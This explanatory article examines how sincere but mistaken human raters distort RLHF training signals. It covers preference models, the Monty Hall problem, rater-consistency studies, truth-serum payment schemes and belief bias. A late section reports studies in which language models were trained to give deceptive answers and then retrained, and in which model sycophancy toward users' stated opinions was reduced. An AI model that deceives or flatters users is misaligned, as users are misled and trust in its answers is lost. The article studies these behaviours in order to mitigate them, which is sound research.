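# Sincere but mistaken human feedback: how supervision can tell good reasoning from correct conclusions

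## What are sincerity, coherence and correctness in a rater's feedback?

In the training of AI language models, human feedback is a person's judgement of a model's answer. The person, called a rater, grades answers or compares them. In a comparison, the rater sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one, and developers use many such choices to train the model further. A choice can be bad because the rater doesn't care and clicks at random. A rater can also read both replies closely, give an honest opinion and be wrong, or approve a true answer because of an argument that does not support it.

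Feedback is sincere if it reports what the rater believes after making an effort to judge. It is coherent if its judgements and reasons are consistent with each other, whether or not they are true. It is correct if it matches the facts. Feedback can have any one of these properties without the other two, and the standard training method does not record any of them separately.

### How a comparison becomes a training signal

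That method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that a statistical model predicts people will prefer. In *Position*, a critique of the practice, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) divide RLHF into three stages: raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers adjust the language model to maximise the predicted preference.

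The first stage produces a list of triples, each containing a question, the preferred answer and the rejected one. The second stage trains a reward model to predict how people would score an answer. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers often build this model by replacing the final output layer of a pretrained language model with one that outputs a single number.

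Raters never supplied such numbers, though. They only said which of two answers was better. The Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, bridges the gap. It assumes that each answer has a hidden score $r$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one answer depends on how far its score exceeds the other's. In the form that *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

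When two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance.

Training uses this formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives the usual penalty for each recorded choice as $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $x$ is the question, $y^+$ the preferred answer and $y^-$ the rejected one. The penalty is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two equally, 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Reducing the total penalty over the whole dataset therefore pushes the scores of preferred answers up and those of rejected answers down. In the third stage, developers "tilt" the language model by the reward, in the words of *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference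 Alignment* (2026). They start from the probabilities the model already gives its possible answers, then raise those of high-reward answers and lower the others.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The formula also has no term for truth. If 80% of raters prefer the first answer, its best-fitting lead is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39, whether those raters are right or wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth like the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people judge under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. The formula also assumes that a single reward lies behind everybody's choices, which *A Markov Chain Approach* calls a strong assumption, since raters differ.

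### Honesty, consistency and truth

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2002) names two basic virtues of truth, accuracy and sincerity. Accuracy means doing one's best to acquire true beliefs, and sincerity means that "what you say reveals what you believe". Someone can have accuracy in this sense and still be wrong. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book gives the example of someone in a primitive society who shouts a warning whenever a bear seems to approach, when each time it is an enemy in a bear suit. The warning is false, even though the shouter is sincere and has been as careful as anyone could reasonably ask. The reviewer uses the case to challenge Williams's view of truth, but it also shows how an informant can have both virtues and be mistaken.

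Sincere feedback, as defined above, requires both Sincerity and Accuracy in Williams's sense. A rater who skims two answers and honestly reports a first impression has Sincerity but not Accuracy. A rater with both can still give incorrect feedback.

The idea of coherence used here comes from the psychologist Kenneth Hammond, who sorted research on human judgement by the test it applies. Dunwoody (2009), in *Introduction to the special issue*, reproduces Hammond's 1996 statements. Researchers who use a correspondence test check whether a judgement agrees with events in the world, and rarely ask whether the person reached it rationally. Researchers who use a coherence test check whether a judgement is internally consistent or meets a formal standard such as a statistical model, regardless of its accuracy, which sometimes cannot be checked. Hammond thought the choice of test largely decides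 how competent people look, since they do badly on coherence tests and rather well on correspondence tests.

A judgement can have coherence without correspondence, or correspondence without coherence. Dunwoody cites an argument by Tape that many medical treatments based on theory and logic persist despite evidence against them from outcomes. The two can also go together. Another study in the same journal issue, on golf putting, found a strong correlation between measures of each. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, complains that the meanings of both terms have shifted since Hammond introduced them, causing confusion. Correctness here is close to Hammond's correspondence. Coherence here is narrower than in some later usage. It requires that a rater's own judgements and reasons not contradict one another, but not that they agree with those of other raters. On a pure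 question of taste, there may be no fact for feedback to match, in which case we can ask a rater only for sincerity and coherence.

### A puzzle that separates them

The Monty Hall problem is a probability puzzle with a provable answer that most people sincerely reject. A prize is equally likely to be behind door A, B or C. A contestant picks door A. The host, who knows where the prize is, must then open one of the other two doors without revealing the prize, choosing at random if both are empty. The host opens door C. How likely is it that the prize is behind door B?

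The answer is two thirds. Wilcox (2024), in *Likelihood neglect bias and the mental simulations approach*, derives it from the chance of the host opening C in each case: one half if the prize is behind A, certainty if it is behind B, and zero if it is behind C. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

$$P(B \mid \text{host opens } C) = \frac{1 \times \frac13}{\frac12 \times \frac13 + 1 \times \frac13 + 0 \times \frac13} = \frac23$$

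When Marilyn vos Savant printed this answer in *Parade* magazine in 1990, about 10,000 readers wrote in, most to say she was wrong. Wilcox's experiment shows more exactly where people go wrong. He recruited American adults who had not met the puzzle, paid them $9 plus $6 for correct answers to certain questions, and excluded anyone who failed basic comprehension checks. Of the 50 people in the control group, who had no training, 40 correctly stated the chance of the host opening door C (one half if the prize is behind A, certain if it is behind B) but still judged A and B equally likely to hide the prize.

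Those 40 people are a fair model of a sincere but mistaken rater. They were also incoherent, because their beliefs about the host contradicted their beliefs about the doors. Someone who misread the rules, and thought the host had opened a door at random and happened to find it empty, would reach one half without contradiction. Both would tell a developer "one half", and the developer couldn't tell which kind of mistake lay behind the answer.

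### Valid, sound and persuasive arguments

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. It is persuasive if it gets its audience to accept the conclusion, which depends on the audience as much as on the argument. Argument quality is how well the stated reasons support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Ghafouri and colleagues use "validity" differently, to mean whether a rating measures what it is supposed to measure.

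A model might answer the Monty Hall question in any of these ways:

- The host-rule answer: if the prize is behind A, the host opens C half the time; if it is behind B, the host always opens C; the doors started out equal, so B is now twice as likely as A, which makes two thirds. The conclusion is right and the argument sound.
- The pooled-doors answer: doors B and C had two thirds of the chance between them, and C is now out, so the whole two thirds passes to B. The conclusion is right and the argument is bad.
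- The random-host answer: the host opened one of the other doors at random and it happened to be empty, which was equally likely with the prize behind A or behind B, so the chance is one half. The conclusion is wrong, but it follows validly from a false premise.
- The two-doors answer: two doors remain closed and the prize is behind one of them, so each has a chance of one half. The conclusion is wrong and the argument is bad, since two possibilities need not be equally likely.

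Many people explain the puzzle with the pooled-doors answer, so calling it "bad" needs some defence. The answer ignores how the host chose which door to open. Wilcox changes the puzzle so that a host with two empty doors to choose from opens C only 10% of the time. The right answer becomes 10/11, or about 91%, but the pooled-doors reasoning still gives two thirds. It also gives two thirds if the host opens a door blindly and happens to miss the prize, when the right answer is one half. Wilcox compares arguments of this kind to a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Adding the premise that the host chooses evenly between empty doors could repair the answer, but it does not follow as written.

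An explanation can persuade people of a true conclusion without showing them why it is true. Scientific American's *See Why Everyone Gets the Monty Hall Puzzle Wrong* describes how statistics professors often explain the puzzle using 100 doors. The host opens 98 of them, skipping only the contestant's door and number 72, so switching wins 99% of the time. The mathematician Jason Rosenhouse told the magazine that people usually believe the explanation at that point, but that it "doesn't quite get at the mathematical issue".

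### How a mistaken rater would grade the four answers

Suppose a rater sincerely believes that the chance is one half. Suppose also, generously, that the rater can tell whether a conclusion follows from its stated premises, regardless of whether it seems true. The rater scores each answer's conclusion and inference separately, giving each a 1 or 0, and a developer averages the two marks.

| Answer | What it really is | Mark for conclusion | Mark for inference | Average |
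|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-rule | Right, sound argument | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pooled-doors | Right, bad argument | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random-host | Wrong, valid from a false premise | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two-doors | Wrong, bad argument | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The rater was honest and marked every inference correctly, but the only faultless answer tied with the only one that got nothing right, and the highest mark went to an answer with a false premise and a false conclusion. A rater who knew the solution would have averaged 1 for host-rule, 0.5 for pooled-doors, 0.5 for random-host and 0 for two-doors. The two raters disagree only about conclusions, but nobody could tell that from the averages.

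A comparison carries even less information. Suppose the mistaken rater prefers the random-host answer to the pooled-doors answer. The rater would make that choice whether they graded conclusions, inferences or both. Now suppose many such raters compare the host-rule answer with the two-doors answer, and half grade the conclusion while the other half grade the inference. The votes split evenly, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a lead of zero, as it would if every rater had found the two answers equally good.

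Asking raters to grade soundness would not avoid this problem. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so a rater who is certain that the conclusion is false must, to stay coherent, reject a premise or a step. Validity is the part of soundness that a person can in principle grade without knowing the answer, and the table assumed a rater who can. But people are prone to belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument as stronger because they already believe its conclusion. A rater with this bias might well pass the two-doors inference, which is probably their own, and fail the host-rule inference.

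It is at least possible in practice to keep the two marks separate. Kemmann's *Replication of Study 1 by Krauss & Wang* (2024) describes a 2003 experiment on the same puzzle in which Krauss and Wang counted correct answers and correct justifications separately.

### Random and systematic error

Averaging many ratings cancels out most random error, which differs from rater to rater, but not systematic error, which raters share or repeat. We can write each rating as $q + b + e_i$, where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $b$ is a systematic error that all raters share and $e_i$ is the random error of rater $i$. If the random errors are independent, with a typical size of 2 points, averaging 100 ratings reduces the random error to about 0.2 points but leaves $b$ unchanged.

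Specialists in educational testing have long dealt with the repeated kind. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied their methods to 15 trained raters who had scored summaries of news articles on seven-point scales. Some raters were consistently lenient and others consistently severe, and the ranking of the systems that wrote the summaries shifted after the correction. Their statistical model sets the log-odds of a summary receiving one score rather than the score just below it at

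$$\theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

where $\theta_n$ is the summary's quality, $\delta_i$ the difficulty of the criterion, $\rho_j$ the severity of the rater and $\tau_{jk}$ that rater's threshold for the higher score. The correction works because raters overlap: one person's harshness shows up against other people's scores for the same material. It cannot reach an error that everybody makes. Lower every $\rho_j$ by one and every $\theta_n$ by one, and all the predicted probabilities stay the same, so a leniency common to all 15 raters would pass for good summaries. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish themselves note that consistent raters may be inaccurate.

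Ghafouri and colleagues list three conditions under which disagreement among raters is mostly random error: the raters share an understanding of what they are evaluating, they hold stable views, and the interface records those views without distortion. These conditions are sensible for questions of value, where a developer wants to measure settled opinions, but they are not enough for questions of fact. Wilcox's participants could have met all three, and asking 5,000 people like them instead of 50 would have measured the share who say "one half" more precisely without changing the majority answer.

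Researchers have therefore also tried changing what people judge and what help they get in judging it. Outcome supervision rewards a model only for its final answer, while process supervision rewards it for the individual steps of its reasoning. In consultancy, experimenters assign a model an answer, and it argues for that answer to a judge, a rater who rules on the question after hearing the arguments. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to argue for. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge picks the winner.

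## Do raters report what they really think?

Sincere feedback requires a rater to have a belief and to make some effort to find it. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion about, usually to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Raters do this too, and a developer who sees only their clicks cannot tell these answers from considered ones.

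### Answers without opinions

The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) analysed a survey in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two consecutive rounds, compared with the 10 expected if everyone had flipped a coin. First-round answers predicted third-round answers just as well as second-round answers did, whereas if opinions had been gradually changing, the second round would have been the better predictor. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in housing and electric power, the data almost perfectly fitted a model in which some people had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random. Converse estimated that those with fixed opinions made up less than 20% of the electorate.

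Researchers call the random answers non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who hold no real opinion on the question. People who had raised a subject unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it, which suggests that the randomness wasn't just due to bad questions.

In RLHF, non-attitudes can look like disagreement. Suppose half the raters prefer answer A to answer B, and the other half have no opinion and pick at random. A gets 75% of the votes, and the Bradley–Terry model fits a reward for A that is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, higher than the reward for B. It would fit the same difference if every rater had an opinion and a quarter of them preferred B.

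Jon Krosnick (1991) described a related habit, satisficing, in which respondents settle for an answer that seems good enough instead of working out the best one. A hurried rater who picks the longer reply is satisficing. In Bernard Williams's terms, such a rater has at best Sincerity but not Accuracy.

People can also form preferences only when asked about them. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Paul Slovic (1995), who argued that people do not carry around complete rankings but build preferences on the spot from whatever seems relevant. People sometimes choose A over B and then give B the higher score on a numerical scale. Training on their choices would push a model towards A, while training on their scores would push it towards B. A preference formed this way can be sincere, because it is what the rater thinks at that moment, but another wording or format might have produced a different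 one.

### Testing raters for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. In each example below, the same person scored the same chatbot reply on a 100-point scale on different occasions.

| Type | What lies behind the rating | Example | Suggested handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
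| Constructed preference | A judgement built on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question; interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A confusing task or an inattentive rater | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | A reply agreeing with a criticism of people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 | Train on it |

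To tell these apart, a developer has to ask more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests: repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of the two replies, or compare a rater's positions on different items that concern the same value. For repeated items, a rater's consistency is the share of items on which the two ratings agree to within some tolerance $\tau$, such as 15 points:

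$$\text{Temp}_a = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_a(x,t_1) - r_a(x,t_2)| \le \tau\,\big]$$

Here $X$ is the set of repeated items, $r_a(x,t)$ is rater $a$'s score for item $x$ at time $t$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Low consistency over time suggests non-attitudes, and sensitivity to wording suggests constructed preferences. By the paper's estimate, repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 job.

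In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of very similar items scored by the same person. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The prompt or the reply differed slightly in 71 of those 136, so the rater may have had a reason for the gap. The strictest comparison required the same prompt, reply and model, which left 44 cases with an average gap of 35 points. The researchers classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

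Those are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. They also depend on the researchers' own judgement. For example, the researchers classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or a thank-you as a non-attitude, and one of their criteria was whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content.

The paper also reports a much worse-looking figure for PRISM, where the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. In a wider pool of pairs in the appendix, the rate is about 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical. Two identical prompts can receive replies of very different quality, so a large part of this inconsistency may reflect the replies rather than the raters.

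The second dataset comes from *PluriHarms*, in which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. They favoured borderline cases, aiming for 64% of the prompts to lie near the middle of the scale. Nobody rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar prompts instead.

On the three pairs judged equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the request. However, only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and some of the decisions are open to dispute. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, one prompt specifies "without exploiting them" and the other asks for "detailed steps", so a rater who scored them differently might just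 have been reading closely.

In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly worse, but 7.9% of the paired ratings scored the milder prompt more than 15 points higher. Adding these to the large gaps on equivalent prompts gives 78 inconsistent cases out of 673, or 11.6%. The paper's more prominent figure of 36% includes every gap of at least 15 points, even the 106 cases in which the rater correctly scored the worse prompt higher.

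### Removing the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. For this they used a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and compared the variance of a rater's scores within a theme with the variance they would expect from a random selection of that rater's scores:

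$$\text{Inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}[\text{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)]}$$

They split the raters at the median of this ratio and simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50.

The effect looks smaller in the appendix than in the headline figures. Compared with panels drawn from all the raters, panels from the consistent half gave a different label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the inconsistent half for 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, which is probably where the 18.6% comes from. If so, dropping the inconsistent raters changes only 17 labels, or 11.3%. The 13 points are the difference between the two halves' average ratings. Since the halves are about the same size, dropping one would move the overall mean by only 6 or 7 points. Changing 11% of the labels is still a lot,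 but most of the prompts in this dataset are borderline, and those are the ones whose labels change most easily.

The ratio also isn't a retest, because prompts on one theme differ in severity. Someone who carefully separates mild cases from serious ones gets a higher ratio than someone who rates them all 90. The consistent raters were also stricter, with a correlation of −0.65 between the ratio and the mean harm rating. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret this as a sign that unstable judgements tend to be permissive, but some of the correlation may arise because strict raters bunch their scores near the top of the scale. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

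A developer could not easily have screened these raters out in advance, because age, education, politics and the other traits in the data barely predicted who would be inconsistent. They predicted who would be harsh slightly better. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, although all the traits together explained only about 2% of the variance.

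### What a consistency test misses

A rater who consistently misreads the question will pass all of these tests except perhaps the comparison across items. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. All three can be sincere and consistent while answering different questions. The paper recommends looking for such misreadings by interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or by checking statistically whether an item works differently in different groups.

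Raters who are consistently insincere also pass a retest. A rater who always clicks the longer reply, whichever one they think is better, will click it again next week. Repeating questions doesn't change that rater's incentives, though economists have tried to change incentives with payment schemes.

### Paying for honesty without an answer key

A developer who has an answer key can pay raters for correct answers. Paying raters for agreeing with each other is the obvious substitute when there is no key, but it gives anyone who expects to be in the minority a financial incentive to hide their real opinion.

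Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction as a way around this in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The person running the scheme uses each rater's report to forecast what another rater will say, then pays the first rater according to how good the forecast was.

Take the Monty Hall problem again, where the right answer is "two thirds" and most people believe "one half". Suppose raters know that the share of people who believe "one half" is either 80% or 40%, with equal probability. A rater's own belief is then evidence about which share is correct. By Bayes' theorem, a rater who believes "one half" expects 67% of the others to say "one half", while a rater who believes "two thirds" expects only 50% to say it.

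The organiser applies the same calculation to each rater's report to forecast what a randomly chosen peer will say. The forecast gives the peer a 67% chance of saying "one half" if the rater says "one half", and a 50% chance if the rater says "two thirds". The rater is paid $2 plus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the peer's actual answer. Under this kind of payment, people expect to earn most when the forecast matches what they really think.

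If everyone else is honest, a rater who believes "two thirds" expects $1.31 for saying so and $1.25 for saying "one half". A rater who believes "one half" expects $1.36 for saying so and $1.31 for saying "two thirds". Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to change strategy. But the organiser has to know the raters' starting beliefs (the 80%, the 40% and the even odds), and in practice would rarely know them.

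### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes that requirement by asking each rater for two things: an answer, and a prediction of how many raters will give each answer. It pays for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted, and for accurate predictions. A rater $r$ who gives answer $k$ receives

$$u_r = \underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}} + \;\alpha\underbrace{\sum_j \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_{r,j}}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}$$

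where $\bar x_j$ is the share of raters who gave answer $j$, $\bar y_j$ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, $y_{r,j}$ is rater $r$'s own prediction, and $\alpha$ is a positive weight, set to 1 here. The prediction score is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

Suppose that 80% of a large group believe "one half" and everyone answers honestly. The geometric mean of the predictions for "one half" is $0.667^{0.8} \times 0.5^{0.2}$, or about 63%. The actual share is 80%, so "one half" is surprisingly common and scores $\ln(0.80/0.63) = 0.24$. For "two thirds", the geometric mean is 36%, but the actual share is only 20%.

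| | Says "one half" | Says "two thirds" |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for "one half" | 67% | 50% |
| Information score | +0.24 | −0.59 |
| Prediction score | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| Total | +0.20 | −0.78 |

The people with the right answer lose, but given what they knew, they could expect a lower score from lying. They thought it three times as likely that only 40% of people believed "one half", in which case "two thirds" would have earned an information score of +0.34 and "one half" −0.34. Averaged over both possibilities, they expected +0.11 for honesty and −0.19 for lying. Those who believed "one half" expected +0.05 for honesty and −0.28 for lying. In a large group, switching answers has almost no effect on a rater's prediction score, so honesty is again an equilibrium.

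This works because people treat their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Raters who hold an opinion think more people share it than raters who disagree with it think, so they expect the group to underestimate how common it is.

None of these payments depends on where the prize is. In the blind-host version of the puzzle, where "one half" is right, raters with the same beliefs and expectations would have received exactly the same payments. The scheme rewards people for reporting what they believe, even if they all believe the same falsehood. (The related "surprisingly popular" rule uses the gap between actual and predicted shares to choose an answer, and it would choose "one half" here.)

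Prelec's scheme needs strong assumptions even to elicit sincere answers. Raters must start with the same view of how opinion might be distributed, update it correctly on their own opinion, and care about the payment. Raters with different opinions must also form different expectations about the group. The group must be large, and how large depends on the raters' starting beliefs, which the organiser doesn't know. A robust version by Witkowski and Parkes (2012) works for groups as small as three, but only on questions with two possible answers. Lehmann (2024) reviews the many schemes that followed Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

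### Equilibria without information

Honest reporting may be only one of several equilibria. In the peer prediction example, if every rater says "one half" regardless of what they believe, each earns $1.59, more than any honest rater expected. A rater who alone switches to "two thirds" earns only $1.31. Always saying "one half" also takes less effort, because raters don't have to read the question.

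The Bayesian truth serum doesn't reward raters for all giving the same answer. If they also predict that everyone will give it, the actual and predicted shares are equal and each rater scores zero. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) prove more generally that, in a large group, no rule shared by all raters for turning beliefs into answers gives a higher expected information score than honesty. However, one dishonest rule ties with honesty. If all raters report the opposite of what they believe and adjust their predictions to match, the labels are swapped but the scores stay the same. With $\alpha = 1$, the scores always add up to zero, so honesty cannot give the group a higher total score than another equilibrium does.

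Kong and colleagues (2016) studied when honesty is the equilibrium that pays raters the most. Shnayder and colleagues (2016) instead scored raters across several questions. In such schemes, the organiser can compare how often two raters agree on the same question with how often their answers match on different questions. A rater who always picks the first reply matches others equally often in both cases, and so gains nothing.

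### Truth serums for language models

Two research teams used these ideas in 2026 to score the answers of AI models, with models taking the place of human respondents. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward a model's answer $A_s$ for helping a third model, the "expert", predict another model's answer $A_t$:

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

If all the models share the same starting beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected reward. Qiu and colleagues show that with enough models, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when starting beliefs differ. Their theorems do not cover collusion.

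In their experiment, they trained the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, then retrained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction, without using any correct answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. The answers came from four copies of one model, only one of which was instructed to deceive, so the deceptive copy was outnumbered. The same retraining made little difference to models that had not been trained to deceive, as one would expect if the method restores honesty without adding knowledge.

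Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of a model to adapt its answers to what the user seems to believe. They gave a model true/false questions along with a user's opinion, sampled 64 responses to each, and scored them as if they came from 64 raters. On the small model SmolLM3-3B, the share of test questions where the user's opinion changed the answer fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy rose from 80% to 93% when the opinion was included, but fell by 2 points when it wasn't.

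The results for four other small models were weaker. Only Phi-3 showed a significant drop in sycophancy on these questions, and only under one of the two prompts. The researchers had to pick that version of Phi-3 by hand because, with further training, it collapsed into giving one answer to everything. SmolLM3 also collapsed this way when they removed the reward for accurate predictions, so the uninformative equilibrium is also a problem in practice.

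Theory was a poor guide to which rewards would reduce sycophancy. Rewarding only the predictions cut SmolLM3's sycophancy by 14 points, although that reward does not depend on whether a response's own answer is honest. The robust version for small groups, which has the stronger guarantee of honesty, did not significantly reduce sycophancy.

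## What do sincere raters get wrong?

At best, a truth serum gets raters to report what they believe. The mistaken rater in the Monty Hall table believed something false but could still tell whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Experiments suggest that this assumption was too optimistic. People tend to grade an argument higher when they agree with its conclusion, and they tend to miss more factual errors when an answer is written confidently.

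### Bad arguments for believable conclusions

The standard experiment on belief bias uses syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about three categories. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students at Plymouth Polytechnic short arguments, mostly embedded in prose passages. They told the students to assume all the information was true and asked whether a conclusion necessarily followed. Half the arguments were valid, and half of both the valid and the invalid arguments had believable conclusions.

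One of their valid arguments, slightly reworded, has the premises that no cigarettes are cheap and that some addictive things are cheap, and concludes that some addictive things are not cigarettes. An invalid one has the same conclusion, but its premises are that no addictive things are cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. Those premises prove only that some cigarettes are not addictive, so every addictive thing could still be a cigarette.

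These are the percentages of arguments that the students accepted as valid:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the argument was valid. They were right 92% of the time when logic and belief agreed, and 27% of the time when they conflicted. For the third experiment, Evans and his co-authors rewrote the instructions to stress that students should answer yes only if the conclusion followed logically from the passage, and repeated this at the end. The students still accepted two thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The argument that the odds in the Monty Hall problem are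 even because two doors remain is also invalid, and most people find its conclusion believable.

In the second experiment, the researchers also recorded how 48 students explained their decisions. Of the 29 who correctly accepted the valid argument with the unbelievable conclusion, 24 mentioned both premises. Only one of the 19 who rejected it mentioned both. A developer might therefore learn something by asking raters which premises they relied on. The explanations could be rationalisations, though, and Evans and colleagues found a small belief bias even among students who seemed to reason from the premises.

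### Sensitivity and response bias

Belief could affect these answers by making people worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones, or by making them more willing to call any argument with a believable conclusion valid. Psychologists can measure these two effects separately using signal detection theory.

The theory assumes that each argument gives the rater an impression of strength. Impressions vary, but valid arguments seem stronger on average, and the rater accepts any argument whose strength exceeds some threshold. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average strength of valid and invalid arguments, measured in standard deviations. Response bias, written $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative $c$ means a lenient rater. If $H$ is the share of valid arguments that the rater accepts (the hit rate) and $F$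 the share of invalid ones (the false alarm rate), then

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right]$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, such as 0 for 50% and 1.41 for 92%. These formulas assume that the strengths of valid and invalid arguments are equally spread out. Applied to the acceptance rates above, they give:

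| Experiment | Sensitivity, believable | Sensitivity, unbelievable | Bias, believable | Bias, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.30 | −1.41 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.43 | −0.75 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.63 | −0.89 | 0.74 |

Both measures change. The students were much more lenient towards believable conclusions, and also worse at telling good arguments for them from bad ones.

Most psychologists before 2010 measured this second effect by subtracting the acceptance rate for invalid arguments from the rate for valid ones, which can mislead because the gap also depends on how lenient the rater is. In the second experiment, the gap was 20 percentage points for believable conclusions and 49 for unbelievable ones, so people seemed to reason better about conclusions they doubted. But a rater with a sensitivity of 1 and a neutral threshold accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid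 ones, a gap of 38 points. If the same rater becomes much more lenient ($c = -1.5$), the figures are 98% and 84%, a gap of 14 points, although the rater is just as good at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

### Does belief affect reasoning or only leniency?

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) argued in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs* that this had happened in decades of research, and that belief bias is "simply a response bias effect". They asked people how confident they were in each answer. A researcher can then count only the most confident "valid" responses as acceptances, and add the less confident ones step by step. Each cut-off gives a different hit rate and false alarm rate, and plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

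The shape of the curve matters because subtraction implicitly assumes a straight line. Suppose a rater recognises whether an argument is valid with probability $D$, and otherwise guesses "valid" with probability $g$. Then

$$H = D + (1-D)g, \qquad F = (1-D)g, \qquad H - F = D$$

If this model were right, subtraction would exactly measure the ability to recognise validity, and changing $g$ would move the rater along a straight line. Dube and colleagues found curves instead, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions fell on the same curve, as expected if belief changed only the threshold.

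Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen disagreed in a 2011 reply, arguing that a curve built from confidence ratings does not refute a model of yes-or-no answers. They thought a straight line fitted those answers well. In their reanalysis, belief bias was more than a response bias.

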